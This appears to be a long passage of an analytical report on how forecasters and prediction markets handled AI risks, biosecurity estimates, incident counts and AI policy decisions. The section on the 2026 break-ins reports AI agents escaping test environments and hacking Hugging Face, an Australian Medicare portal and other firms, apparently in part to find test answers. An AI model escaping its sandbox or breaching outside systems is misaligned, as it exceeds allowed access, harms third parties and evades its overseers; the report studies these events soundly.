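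A company's rating is partly its own decision, and it can change the scale, as OpenAI did with persuasion in April 2025. The questions attracted little interest outside the survey. Metaculus' copy of the cybersecurity question, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI*, had eight forecasters.

### Biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* found a similar underestimate among specialists. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

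Most participants expected AI to reach that standard after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already reached the standard by April 2025.

The two risk figures limit how likely the experts could have thought an early success. If *c* is the chance that AI passes the test in time to matter, then

overall risk = *c* × 1.5% + (1 − *c*) × risk if AI does not pass.

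Even if the risk without a pass were zero, *c* could be at most 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Medians from separate questions may not be exactly consistent, but these agree with the late dates the experts gave.

Taken literally, the conditional forecast implied that o3's result should raise the estimate for 2028 to about 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 people after August 2025, when AI had already passed the test. The panel's median for 2028 was still only 0.3%, even though its definition was slightly wider and included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The panels differed, so this is not a clean comparison, but it is a reason to be careful with conditional forecasts, since people may judge a condition less alarming once it has come true.

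The experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% in a scenario where AI let half of non-experts carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper, their estimate fell back to 0.4% if developers adopted safeguards and the law required screening of orders for genetic material. No outcome can yet confirm either figure.

Parry and colleagues' panel made one forecast that settled quickly. Active Site, a non-profit, was running a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The panel predicted what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

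| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five of 76 people succeeded in one group and four of 77 in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it is strong evidence against the forecasts. The panel's forecast of 27% implied that about 21 people with language models would succeed, and even the superforecasters' 16% implied 12. The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, though with so few forecasters in each group, the differences between them could be chance.

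Three months later, 65 panel members answered again, knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the trial were repeated, they expected a success rate with language models of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on the written test and overestimated how useful it would be in the laboratory. Tripling the odds to correct for a crowd's slowness would have improved the forecast for the test but made the forecast for the laboratory trial much worse. A biological incident would require both knowledge and practical work, so it is hard to know whether to raise or lower a forecast of one.

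### Counting incidents

Instead of asking people, a statistician can fit a trend to past incidents. The AI Incident Database is a public archive that groups news reports by the event they describe. A simple model of its yearly totals is

log(expected incidents in year *t*) = *a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − 2021).

Because the left side is a logarithm, the expected total grows by a constant percentage each year. The last term lets that percentage change after 2021, when the counts began to rise faster. The model is a Poisson regression, so it treats incidents as independent events whose yearly count varies around the expected total.

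A model of this kind, fitted only to earlier years, predicted 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024. The database recorded 98, 149 and 215. The model's average error was about 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple rule that extended the recent average at its recent growth rate. The rule was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024.

The 2023 miss also casts doubt on the assumption that incidents are independent. If 120 independent incidents are expected, the count typically deviates by about 11, the square root of 120, but the 2023 count was 29 higher than expected. One popular product can cause dozens of similar incidents, just as one strong AI model can break several benchmark records. The forecasting model's long-range projections allow for some extra variation, but the width of their ranges was tuned on the same three years, so no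 unused year is left to test it.

The projection for 2030 is 1,250 to 2,500 incidents, which is about 6 to 11 times the 215 recorded in 2024 and about 4 to 8 times the model's estimate of 302 for 2025. The central figure of 1,902 implies growth of about 44% a year.

Nobody can tell from the totals how much of that growth is an increase in harm. The count equals the number of incidents that happen multiplied by the share that are recorded. If incidents grow by 20% a year and the recorded share also grows by 20%, the count grows by 44%. The archive depends on very few people, and one person compiled half of its reports. Even past totals are not fixed. Both 215 and 233 are cited for 2024, and the description of Manifold's loss-of-control market uses 233.

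Counts that software compiles from the news follow press coverage even more closely. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of this type. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The monitor has two entries for this escape, the OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), which is dated two days later and adds a victim.

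Forecasters have nevertheless used the OECD's counts. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) covered health care entries from February to May 2026. The total for those months had risen from 59 in 2024 to 103 in 2025. Early forecasters gave a 72.5% chance to a total between 105 and 134 and only 2% to 165 or more. Growth at the previous year's rate would have taken the total to 180, so these forecasters expected growth in either the harm or the coverage of it to slow sharply.

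An official list of AI incidents might make forecasting questions about them easier to resolve. In Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents* (2025), 37 forecasters gave a 58.5% chance that such a list will exist on 1 January 2030. The list would probably also increase the number of recorded incidents, even if the actual number did not rise.

### The break-ins of 2026

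The Hugging Face case was one of several in 2026 in which AI agents entered other organisations' computers. OpenAI was testing models on hacking problems in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models found an unknown flaw, got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* recounts that Hugging Face reported a break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible.

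OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led other developers to search their records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases from a review of 141,006 test runs. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the tests connected to the internet, while Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation. Google confirmed a similar case from the same contractor's tests, according to a software developer's blog (Willison, 2026).

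| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test | January | September |
| The earliest of the three cases Anthropic found first | April | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test | May | September |
| An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 19 June | 24 September |
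| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | By 16 July | 16 July, with OpenAI's part known on 21 July |

Forecasters had considered this kind of event more than a year earlier. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) opened on 9 May 2025 and covered access to systems outside an AI's "designated environment". In November 2025, the median date from its 16 forecasters was November 2028, with a 25% chance of a date before April 2027. If that 25% is spread evenly from November 2025 to April 2027, the chance of a case by 21 July 2026 was about 12%. The median was too late, but one event with a 12% chance is only weak evidence that the forecast was poor.

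Questions with a distant deadline drew much more confident forecasts. For a reported break-in by an AI system before 2033, the Metaculus (2023) forecast was 95% in June 2025, and traders in Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* gave 88% that April. The forecasters were right that it would happen, but a security team could not have told from these figures alone whether to prepare for 2026 or 2032.

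Crowd forecasts of harm from AI agents can also be too early. In May and June 2023, soon after the release of the first programs that let language models act on their own, 43 Metaculus members forecast when somebody would first report that such a program had done significant real-world harm. Their median forecast was May 2024, and they gave a 75% chance to a date before mid-January 2025. The question was still unresolved in June 2025.

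Several markets that sound relevant would not have counted the break-ins. Manifold's market on major companies required a billion dollars in losses, and no known loss came close. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data*, written by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, covers systems in real-world use and excludes laboratory demonstrations, and most of these agents were being tested. Manifold's 2025 list required malicious intent and an agent with its own goals. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its cases, though it found that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

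In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but in September it called the behaviour misaligned. A market that relied on the developer's description could have settled as No in August or Yes in September on the same facts.

After the Hugging Face attack, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that it had obviously been coming, since AI systems had cheated on tests for years and had recently become expert hackers. Metaculus forecasts made before the attack suggest that people who followed the subject expected this kind of attack but thought it was years away.

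### When an incident comes to light too late

Most incident questions resolve based on what is publicly known by the deadline. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an agent will break into an outside system this year, and a 50% chance that, if it does, someone will disclose it by the deadline. The chance of a Yes is 0.40 × 0.50, or 20%. A price of 20 cents would be accurate for a trader betting on the question, but a reader who took it for the risk of a break-in would underestimate that risk by half.

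There was a 60% chance of no incident and a 20% chance of a hidden one, so if the market resolves No, there is still a 20/80, or 25%, chance that an incident happened.

Disclosure was slower in the first half of 2026 than in this example. The table lists four incidents between January and June, none of which was public by 30 June. A question about break-ins in those six months would have counted none of them if it had closed that day, but all four if it had stayed open until the end of September.

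*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Tom Williams, Information Age, 2026) includes a timeline that shows how long each step took in the Medicare case. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency and then, on 19 June, hacked into Medicare's statistics portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

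Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the prime minister made the breach public on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. The portal held totals and no individual medical histories, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. The government's systems had not detected the breach. A market question on whether such a breach would happen would have settled as No with a deadline of 31 August, when OpenAI already knew about it, or 15 September, when the agency knew too.

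The cases Anthropic disclosed in July affected three organisations. It had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed the incident affecting it. Disclosure therefore depended on how thoroughly Anthropic searched. Its first search missed a January incident, which it found in August among records it was gathering for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

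The same problem affects markets that are still open. Manifold's loss-of-control market requires public documentation by 31 December 2026, so an accident that December would have to become public within days to count. On Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…*, traders gave a 41% chance that a leading laboratory would announce before 2027 that hackers had stolen a model. A Yes requires a theft that the laboratory notices and announces in time. If noticing and announcing each had an 80% chance, a 41% chance of an announcement would imply a 64% chance of theft. One automated trader put the chance of a Yes at 18%.

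### Monitoring known risks and detecting new ones

Schwarz argues in Asterisk that markets help people monitor known risks but do not help them detect new ones. He says traders arrive once a story is large, and that he had not seen a news story that began with a market. Kalshi and Polymarket had 199 conflict markets that settled daily or weekly, and journalists quoted their prices to follow a war already under way.

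His own experience is a partial exception. He learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus in February 2020 and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded. The disease was already in the news, but he learned from the forecast how seriously to take it before most people around him had reacted. Readers who have missed or underrated a known danger can learn of it from a forecast if somebody has already posed the question.

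Metaculus had a question that covered the break-ins, but its forecast changed little as the danger grew. Sixteen people had answered it, and between June and November 2025 their median moved only from June 2029 to November 2028. None of them could have known about the incidents of spring 2026, which even the developers had not found in their own records.

In 2026 the AI researcher Samuel Albanie called for markets on incidents at each laboratory. Standing questions of this kind would already be open before an incident was reported. They would also let readers compare companies, which a question about "an AI" does not. A rise in the market price for one laboratory might prompt an insurer or a regulator to start asking about that laboratory.

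But late disclosure would distort the comparison. Suppose two laboratories each have a 40% chance of an incident. One searches its records thoroughly and has a 90% chance of disclosing an incident in time, while the other has only a 30% chance. Accurate prices would be 36 cents and 12 cents, so the more open laboratory would look three times as dangerous. If customers or investors acted on those prices, they would reward laboratories for not looking for incidents. A separate question on whether each laboratory will publish an audit of its test records would help readers interpret the prices.

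### Rare events and catastrophes

The worst incidents are too rare for us to identify good forecasters by waiting for outcomes. Ten years without an epidemic would have a 97% chance under the biosecurity experts' lower figure of 0.3% a year and an 86% chance under their higher figure of 1.5%, so it would favour the lower figure by only 1.13 to 1. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by 10 to 1.

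Small crowds also contradict themselves on such questions. In one series of Manifold markets, traders at one point gave a 56% chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance of one killing at least 1,000. Any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the first probability can't be higher than the second.

Smaller events that settle soon offer some help because they can be used to test forecasters. The 15 people who had best predicted the results of the Active Site trial, ten of them superforecasters, gave a median risk of 0.18% for a major outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel, and lowered it to 0.10% afterwards. Skill at forecasting a trial of novices may not carry over to forecasting epidemics, but it has been tested and the subjects are related.

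Markets can also underprice catastrophes because the winners may be unable to collect. Suppose a trader thinks a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, and that if it does, there is a 20% chance that the exchange will pay and the money will still be useful. A $1 Yes contract is then worth 1 cent to her (0.05 × 0.20 × 100). She would also sell one for little more than 1 cent, since she sees only a 1% chance of making a payout that matters to her. If everyone shares her view, the price can stay at 1 cent even though nobody thinks the chance of disaster is below 5%. A Yes contract on human extinction is worth nothing at any probability, since nobody would be left to collect.

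Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, tried to avoid this problem with a Manifold market on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. The market is due to be cancelled in 2027, so traders can profit only from changes in the price before then. It once stood at 13%, while an ordinary market on nearly the same question stood at 5%. The higher figure is not necessarily more accurate, because its traders were guessing what later traders would pay, and the market will end without an outcome to check their guesses against. Prediction polls don't need a payout, but if humanity were wiped out, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

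### Whether a bet could reward harm

Any contract on a disaster pays somebody if the disaster happens, which might tempt a trader to cause it. Traders have interfered with simpler markets. The discussion of *Hacking Polymarket* (2026), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, mentions bettors who held hair dryers to weather sensors and intimidated journalists.

A saboteur can win at most the money that others have staked on No. Schwarz found a median trading volume of $82,000 in markets that monitor risks. Sums like that could not plausibly motivate someone to start an epidemic, but they could be enough for someone to provoke a minor breach by an AI agent. Markets on incident counts would be even easier to manipulate, because a trader could submit more reports to a database. An employee who held No contracts could profit by delaying a disclosure until after the deadline.

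Most incident questions so far have run on Manifold and Metaculus, where nobody stakes cash on the outcome, so traders have had little incentive to cause an incident to win a bet. Real-money markets could exclude deliberate harm from their resolution criteria. Manifold's market on major companies already excludes damage by an agent that anyone deployed to cause damage. A saboteur would then have to hide the intent as well as the act. But the exclusion also removes deliberate misuse by criminals, which is one of the dangers readers might most want forecast.

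## How markets have anticipated policy shifts and company decisions

Vetoing a bill or dismissing a chief executive is a deliberate choice, unlike an AI accident, and the people who make such choices often leave public signs of what they intend. Traders also put a lot of money into markets on policy outcomes. In Asterisk, Schwarz counted 1,710 of them on Kalshi and Polymarket, with $1.42 billion in trading.

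Three questions account for 47% of that total. Traders exchanged $288 million on whether the US government would shut down, $238 million on whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to chair the Federal Reserve, and $145 million on whether the US would ban TikTok. The average policy market had about $830,000 in trading, while the median rose only from $24,000 to $30,000 during 2025.

Schwarz thinks most highly of the 196 markets on tariffs, which drew $144 million. Businesses can act on a forecast of which tariffs will take effect and at what level, and he believes the prices were accurate, though he gives no separate score for tariffs. In one of his examples, Polymarket traders put the chance of the US and China reaching a tariff agreement before a 90-day deadline at roughly 60% to 80% through the summer of 2025. The two governments reached one shortly before the deadline.

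Bets on the Trump administration's changeable policies dominate these markets. Much of the money therefore depends on decisions Trump often makes without notice.

### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Trump said he was considering an attack on Iran's nuclear programme. Many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect, but prediction markets put the chance of American strikes by the end of the week at 58%, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Seven B-2 bombers were already on their way to Iran at the time.

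The 58% therefore came very late. On 17 June, Polymarket traders put the chance of a strike by the end of the month at 46%. *Polymarket Odds on U.S. Military Action Against Iran Slide* (2025) describes how the odds had fallen after a report that Trump's team was seeking talks. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States launch a kinetic strike against Iran* (2025) settled as Yes on 23 June. Anyone following the prices would have known that an attack was a serious possibility, but traders thought it only slightly more likely than not even when the bombers were in the air.

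Compared with an expert who had said 20%, the strike favours the market by 58 to 20, or 2.9 to 1. But in the January 2026 market on a strike, which reached 78% and settled as No, an expert who again said 20% would have gained 80 to 22, or 3.6 to 1, which more than cancels the market's earlier advantage. (The comparison is a little unfair to the traders, because 78% was a peak.)

Traders had less warning of the American operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. That night somebody, possibly with inside information, bet just over $32,000 that he would be out of power by the end of January and made more than $400,000, according to Responsible Statecraft. A gain of that size implies that the contract was trading at 7 or 8 cents hours before the operation.

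### Why a timetable helps

When a governor has until a certain date to sign a bill, traders only need to judge what he will do. If an official can act on any day, traders also have to guess when. A ban that is 80% likely within a year has only about a 1.5% chance of coming in a given week, if every week is equally likely.

Decisions are also easier to forecast when many people share in them. If each of 100 legislators independently has a 60% chance of supporting a bill, at least 51 of them will do so about 97% of the time, because individual variations average out. If the decision rests with one official who has a 60% chance of signing the bill, the chance remains 60%. Real legislators follow their parties and one another, so votes are less predictable than this. But they also reveal their positions through speeches, published drafts and committee votes, whereas one official can keep a decision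 private or may not have made it yet.

A public date also prompts somebody to post the question. An unannounced decision may be over before anyone thinks of asking.

This account fits Fan and colleagues' finding that Polymarket traders anticipated scheduled central bank decisions far more reliably than unscheduled events. Having a scheduled date probably helps less than this gap suggests, because central bankers also spend weeks hinting at their decisions.

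### Seven decisions about AI

The table shows who made each decision, how much notice the public had, and what forecasters expected.

| Decision | Who decided | Public notice | Forecast beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Governor | Legal deadline | 77% at least nine days before; about 50% earlier |
| Removal of a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, July 2025 | US Senate | Weeks of debate | Several markets open at least two weeks before |
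| Delay of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, July 2026 | European Parliament and Council | Months of debate and a legal deadline | No known market |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | President | Three days | No known market on the order |
| "Supply chain risk" label for Anthropic, February 2026 | Defense Secretary | Eleven days of reported threats | One market open at least four days before; none known a month before |
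| Removal of OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023 | Company board | None | One market, with a steady price until that day |
| His return five days later | Board, under pressure from staff and investors | Public negotiations | 10% two days before, 55% one day before |

SB 1047 would have regulated the most expensive AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September 2024 to sign or veto it. At one point Manifold traders gave a veto about even odds, which puzzled some observers because the usual veto rate was about 15%. In the online discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one side argued that Newsom cared more about national politics than state legislators did because he wanted to be president. A sceptic replied that the only evidence for a figure above 15% seemed to be the Manifold price itself.

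By 20 September, traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* (2024) gave 77% to a veto, 17% to a signature and 6% to the bill becoming law unsigned. Two other Manifold markets on the bill were within three points of these figures. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, an outcome to which the traders had given about five times the probability implied by the usual veto rate of 15%. Because there was a deadline, traders didn't have to predict when the bill's fate would be settled, but a 23% chance of being wrong remained because the decision was up to one man. On Polymarket (2024), where traders bet real money, 519 people traded $554,000 on whether the bill would become law, about twenty times the median for a policy market.

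In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. Traders who bet against the provision in Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) pointed to the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of bills that need only a simple majority in the Senate. They were right about the outcome, but the Senate removed the provision by a 99–1 vote on 1 July rather than through the Byrd rule. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* says the idea gained momentum quickly and collapsed just as fast.

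The proposal also changed while people were betting on it. For Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025), the market's creator had to decide how large a financial penalty on states would amount to a ban, and ruled that $500 million per state would not but $40 billion might. That market showed 1% and Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) showed 3%, but neither figure is evidence of foresight because both date from after the vote.

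The European delay should have been the easiest of the seven to forecast. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported that by early April, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, both supported postponing them to December 2027 or August 2028. They still had to agree on a text and publish it in time. According to the news site Forkast, only nine of the 27 member states had fully set up their enforcement authorities by June, and the delay took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

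Apparently no forecasting site offered a probability that the delay would arrive in time, which a company could have used that spring to decide whether to pay for compliance work. Metaculus had asked when the AI Act itself would pass. The final forecast on that question (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021) was 30 May 2024, nine days later than the correct answer of 21 May. Lawmakers had nearly finished by the time of that forecast, so its small error is little evidence of the crowd's skill years earlier, when companies were starting to plan.

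### Decisions that came with little or no notice

After Congress failed twice to block state AI laws, Trump turned to an executive order. He announced it on 8 December 2025 and signed it on 11 December, according to LexisNexis (2025). The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) was open at the time, but it covered only laws. A user had asked whether executive action would count, and by 19 November, three weeks before the order, the creator had answered that it would not. Even so, nobody seems to have opened a market on executive action. The price for a law, 24% at one point that winter, was a poor guide to the risk of federal action in general, because an order could become more likely as a law became less likely. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI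 Regulation* explains that the White House turned to an order because its allies had failed to get similar legislation into a defense bill.

A forecast made outside the markets did better. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* cites a prediction, published less than two months before Trump's order, that he would issue one and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. The court has not ruled on the order's constitutionality. The prediction did not include a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

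The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon started over a contract. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement, and the Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. On 16 February 2026, Axios reported that the Pentagon might label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would restrict military contractors' use of its products. The government had previously applied that label only to foreign companies such as Huawei. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* that nobody would have considered the move acceptable a week earlier. That may be why no market seems to have covered the possibility in January.

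The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Entered Its Manhattan Project Era* reports that on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to give in, so the date of the decision was known three days ahead. Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* (2026) was already open by then. Hegseth announced the label on the 27th. Manifold settled that part of the market as Yes, then reopened it because the Pentagon had not completed the paperwork. The 97% it later showed came after the announcement and reflected only the remaining doubt about the paperwork.

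OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive without warning in November 2023. A Manifold market on his position had been open since September, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) points out that its price held steady until the day of the dismissal and then collapsed. The traders may still have judged the risk reasonably, since a 10% chance of leaving within a year means only about a 0.2% chance in any given week.

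Altman's return was easier to follow because much of the struggle was public. Polymarket traders gave it only a 10% chance on Monday 20 November, after news that the board had appointed Emmett Shear, according to CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023). Most of OpenAI's employees then demanded that directors resign, and investors pressed for Altman's reinstatement. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023) reported a price of 55% a day later. Early on Wednesday, OpenAI announced that he would return. If a price of 10% is accurate, it should later reach 55% at most 18% of the time (10/55), so the jump is weak evidence that traders had overreacted to Shear's appointment.

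Anthropic's delay of a training run in November 2026 resembles Altman's dismissal more than his return, because outsiders had no vote or legal deadline to watch and the company chose when to reveal its decision. At best, a forecaster could have estimated how often leading laboratories would announce such delays, but that estimate would have been mostly guesswork with so few earlier cases to go on.

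### Foreseeing a decision or measuring its effects

The Anthropic label drew far more traders after the announcement than before it. The Manifold market that was already open has had 68 traders in total, including any who joined after the announcement. 566 people traded in Manifold's *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs. US government feud?* and 777 in Polymarket's *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by...?* (2026), which opened once the label was news. Exchanges also add questions after a surprise. For example, Kalshi's *Sam Altman out as OpenAI CEO this year?* followed his 2023 dismissal.

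Markets that open late can still be informative about what happens next. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described how traders assessed the damage to Anthropic. A contract on the company reaching a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% on the news, then recovered to 83%. Another contract, which tracked the company's expected value, fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and returned to $550 billion within a day or two. Alexander was impressed because he would not otherwise have considered that the label might do so little harm. His verdict of "no effect" fits the second contract better than the first, which had regained only half of its loss.

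Traders were calm partly because they gave the label only a 28% chance of surviving in court. If a court defeat for the Pentagon would have returned the chance of a $500 billion valuation to 90%, the price of 83% implies a figure *v* for the case in which the label survived:

0.83 = 0.72 × 0.90 + 0.28 × *v*, so *v* = 65%.

On these assumptions, traders thought a lasting label would be costly but far from ruinous. According to FutureSearch, Schwarz's forecasting company, the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and judges struck down the designation under one and upheld the designation under the other.

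The size of the fall also gives a rough idea of how much traders had expected the label. The 90% price just before the announcement should have been an average of two cases, weighted by the chance *s* that Hegseth would carry out his threat:

0.90 = *s* × 0.76 + (1 − *s*) × *n*,

where *n* is what the price would have been if he had backed down. Since *n* cannot exceed 100%, *s* was at most 42%. If *n* was a more plausible 92%, *s* was about 13%. Traders may have overreacted at first, so 83% could be a better measure of the label's effect than 76%. In that case the limit rises to 59% and the more plausible estimate to 22%. Either way, traders in Anthropic's valuation had probably not expected the label, even though Hegseth had set a public deadline.

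## Writing a question that measures what matters

After Hegseth announced the label for Anthropic, Manifold's traders had to wait to learn whether the announcement was enough to count or the Pentagon had to finish the paperwork first. A question writer can prevent most such problems by taking five steps in order: choose the decision the forecast should inform, choose something observable that stands for it, name the source, set the date, and settle the edge cases. Mistakes in the first two steps do the most damage because careful work on the other three can't fix them.

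### Start from the decision

In late January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents built on the agent software OpenClaw. Polymarket soon listed a contract on whether one of these agents would sue a person by 28 February. Yellow's *Can An AI Agent Actually Sue You* reported a price of nearly 45 cents, and Wallstreetcn's *How far is it from AI agents suing humans* (2026) reported that the probability had at one point reached 100%.

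On 1 February, somebody filed a suit in Orange County, North Carolina, with an AI agent as the plaintiff, VnExpress' *Moltbook* reports. The agent's supposed grievance was unpaid work, and the suit sought $100, according to Kenh14's *Một AI khởi kiện con người ra tòa*. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) called the suit a stunt, since an agent has no legal standing to sue. But the rules in Polymarket's *Moltbook AI agent sues a human by Feb 28* required only that a suit be filed, even if a court later dismissed it. Yes last traded at 99.9 cents.

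The high prices were therefore right, but it is hard to think of a decision they could have improved. A company considering whether to let an agent handle its customers' orders needs to know whether a court might make it pay for the agent's mistakes. The 1,372 people who traded the contract were forecasting only whether anyone would file court papers. The company would have learned more from a question on whether a US court will order a business to pay damages for something its AI agent did.

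A simple check is to write down what the reader would do if the forecast were 10% and if it were 60%. If the answers are the same, the question needs changing.

### Find something observable that stands for it

Many decisions depend on which company has the best AI, and several markets use the website Arena to settle that question. An Arena user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, and bets on the company or model with the top score pay out.

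These markets are easy to settle because anybody can open the page at the stated time and read the top line. But that line depends on the page's settings. A market in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December* used scores with "style control" on, which adjusts for features that influence voters, such as an answer's length and formatting. A market in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17* used scores with it off. Both broke ties alphabetically, one by company and the other by model, so Google would win a tie with xAI.

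The winner may also be barely ahead. On Arena's scale, a model that leads by *d* points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its direct comparisons, excluding ties. With a five-point lead, it should win 50.7% of them. Few users could tell two such models apart, but the contract on the leading model's company pays a full dollar and the contract on its rival pays nothing.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes such votes as a measure of how useful people find a model, on a mix of prompts that keeps changing. That is close to what a business choosing a chatbot for the public needs to know. The votes are a weak guide for a government worried about hacking, because someone comparing two short answers can't see what an agent would do with eight hours and access to a network.

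Astral Codex Ten describes an alternative from MNX, a futures exchange that Manifold's Stephen Grugett helped set up. Users can bet on the highest score any AI will reach in 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Pleasant formatting is less likely to decide that market, but any faults in those benchmarks also affect the index.

### Name a source, and expect it to change

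The source used to settle a question can disappear before the question settles. If Arena closes for good, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* will switch to another source, but its *Will any AI model reach … Overall Arena Score by December 31* will settle as No. A buyer of Yes in the second market is therefore also betting that Arena stays open.

Benchmarks change more often than they disappear. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the evidence instead, because the public record could not support the forecast. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Because Costa selected the systems, the percentages do not describe AI models in general, but they show how a question can lose the evidence needed to resolve it.

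Revising a benchmark can change the answer to a forecasting question. When METR revised the tasks it uses to measure time horizons, seven AI systems had results on both versions. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of the two sets of results and found a slope of 1.206, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one (2^1.206). A time horizon that doubled every seven months on the old tasks would double about every 5.8 months on the new ones, without any change in AI. Because the comparison covers only seven systems, the figure could be anywhere from 5.0 to 6.9 months. Anyone forecasting the doubling time therefore needs to know which version will settle the question.

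Sometimes there is no agreed way to convert scores on an old test into scores on its successor. MMLU-Pro, the successor to MMLU, has different questions, more answer options and harder reasoning. Costa compared six systems that had taken both tests. On one common scale for percentages, the new test shifted all the scores by about the same amount, but on another it nearly doubled the gaps between them. A question about "MMLU" should name the version and rule out its successors.

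Test conditions can change while the benchmark stays the same. The same model may score higher if it gets more attempts, more computing time or better tools. If a language model grades the answers, switching to a different grader can change the marks for the same answers. A question should therefore state whether the developer's own best result counts, or only a result from an independent tester with a fixed budget. It should also state the date after which corrections no longer count. The correction to the 2025 OSWorld score would have reversed the outcome of a question with a 70% threshold.

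Some measurements are never published. Nobody had published an estimate of the computing power used to train 19 of the 27 closed systems in the audit, including all of those from 2026. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose files anyone can download, had a METR time horizon. A question on whether an open-weight model will reach a ten-hour time horizon could therefore settle as No because nobody ran the test. METR also produced 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results, so many questions would lose their source if METR changed its plans.

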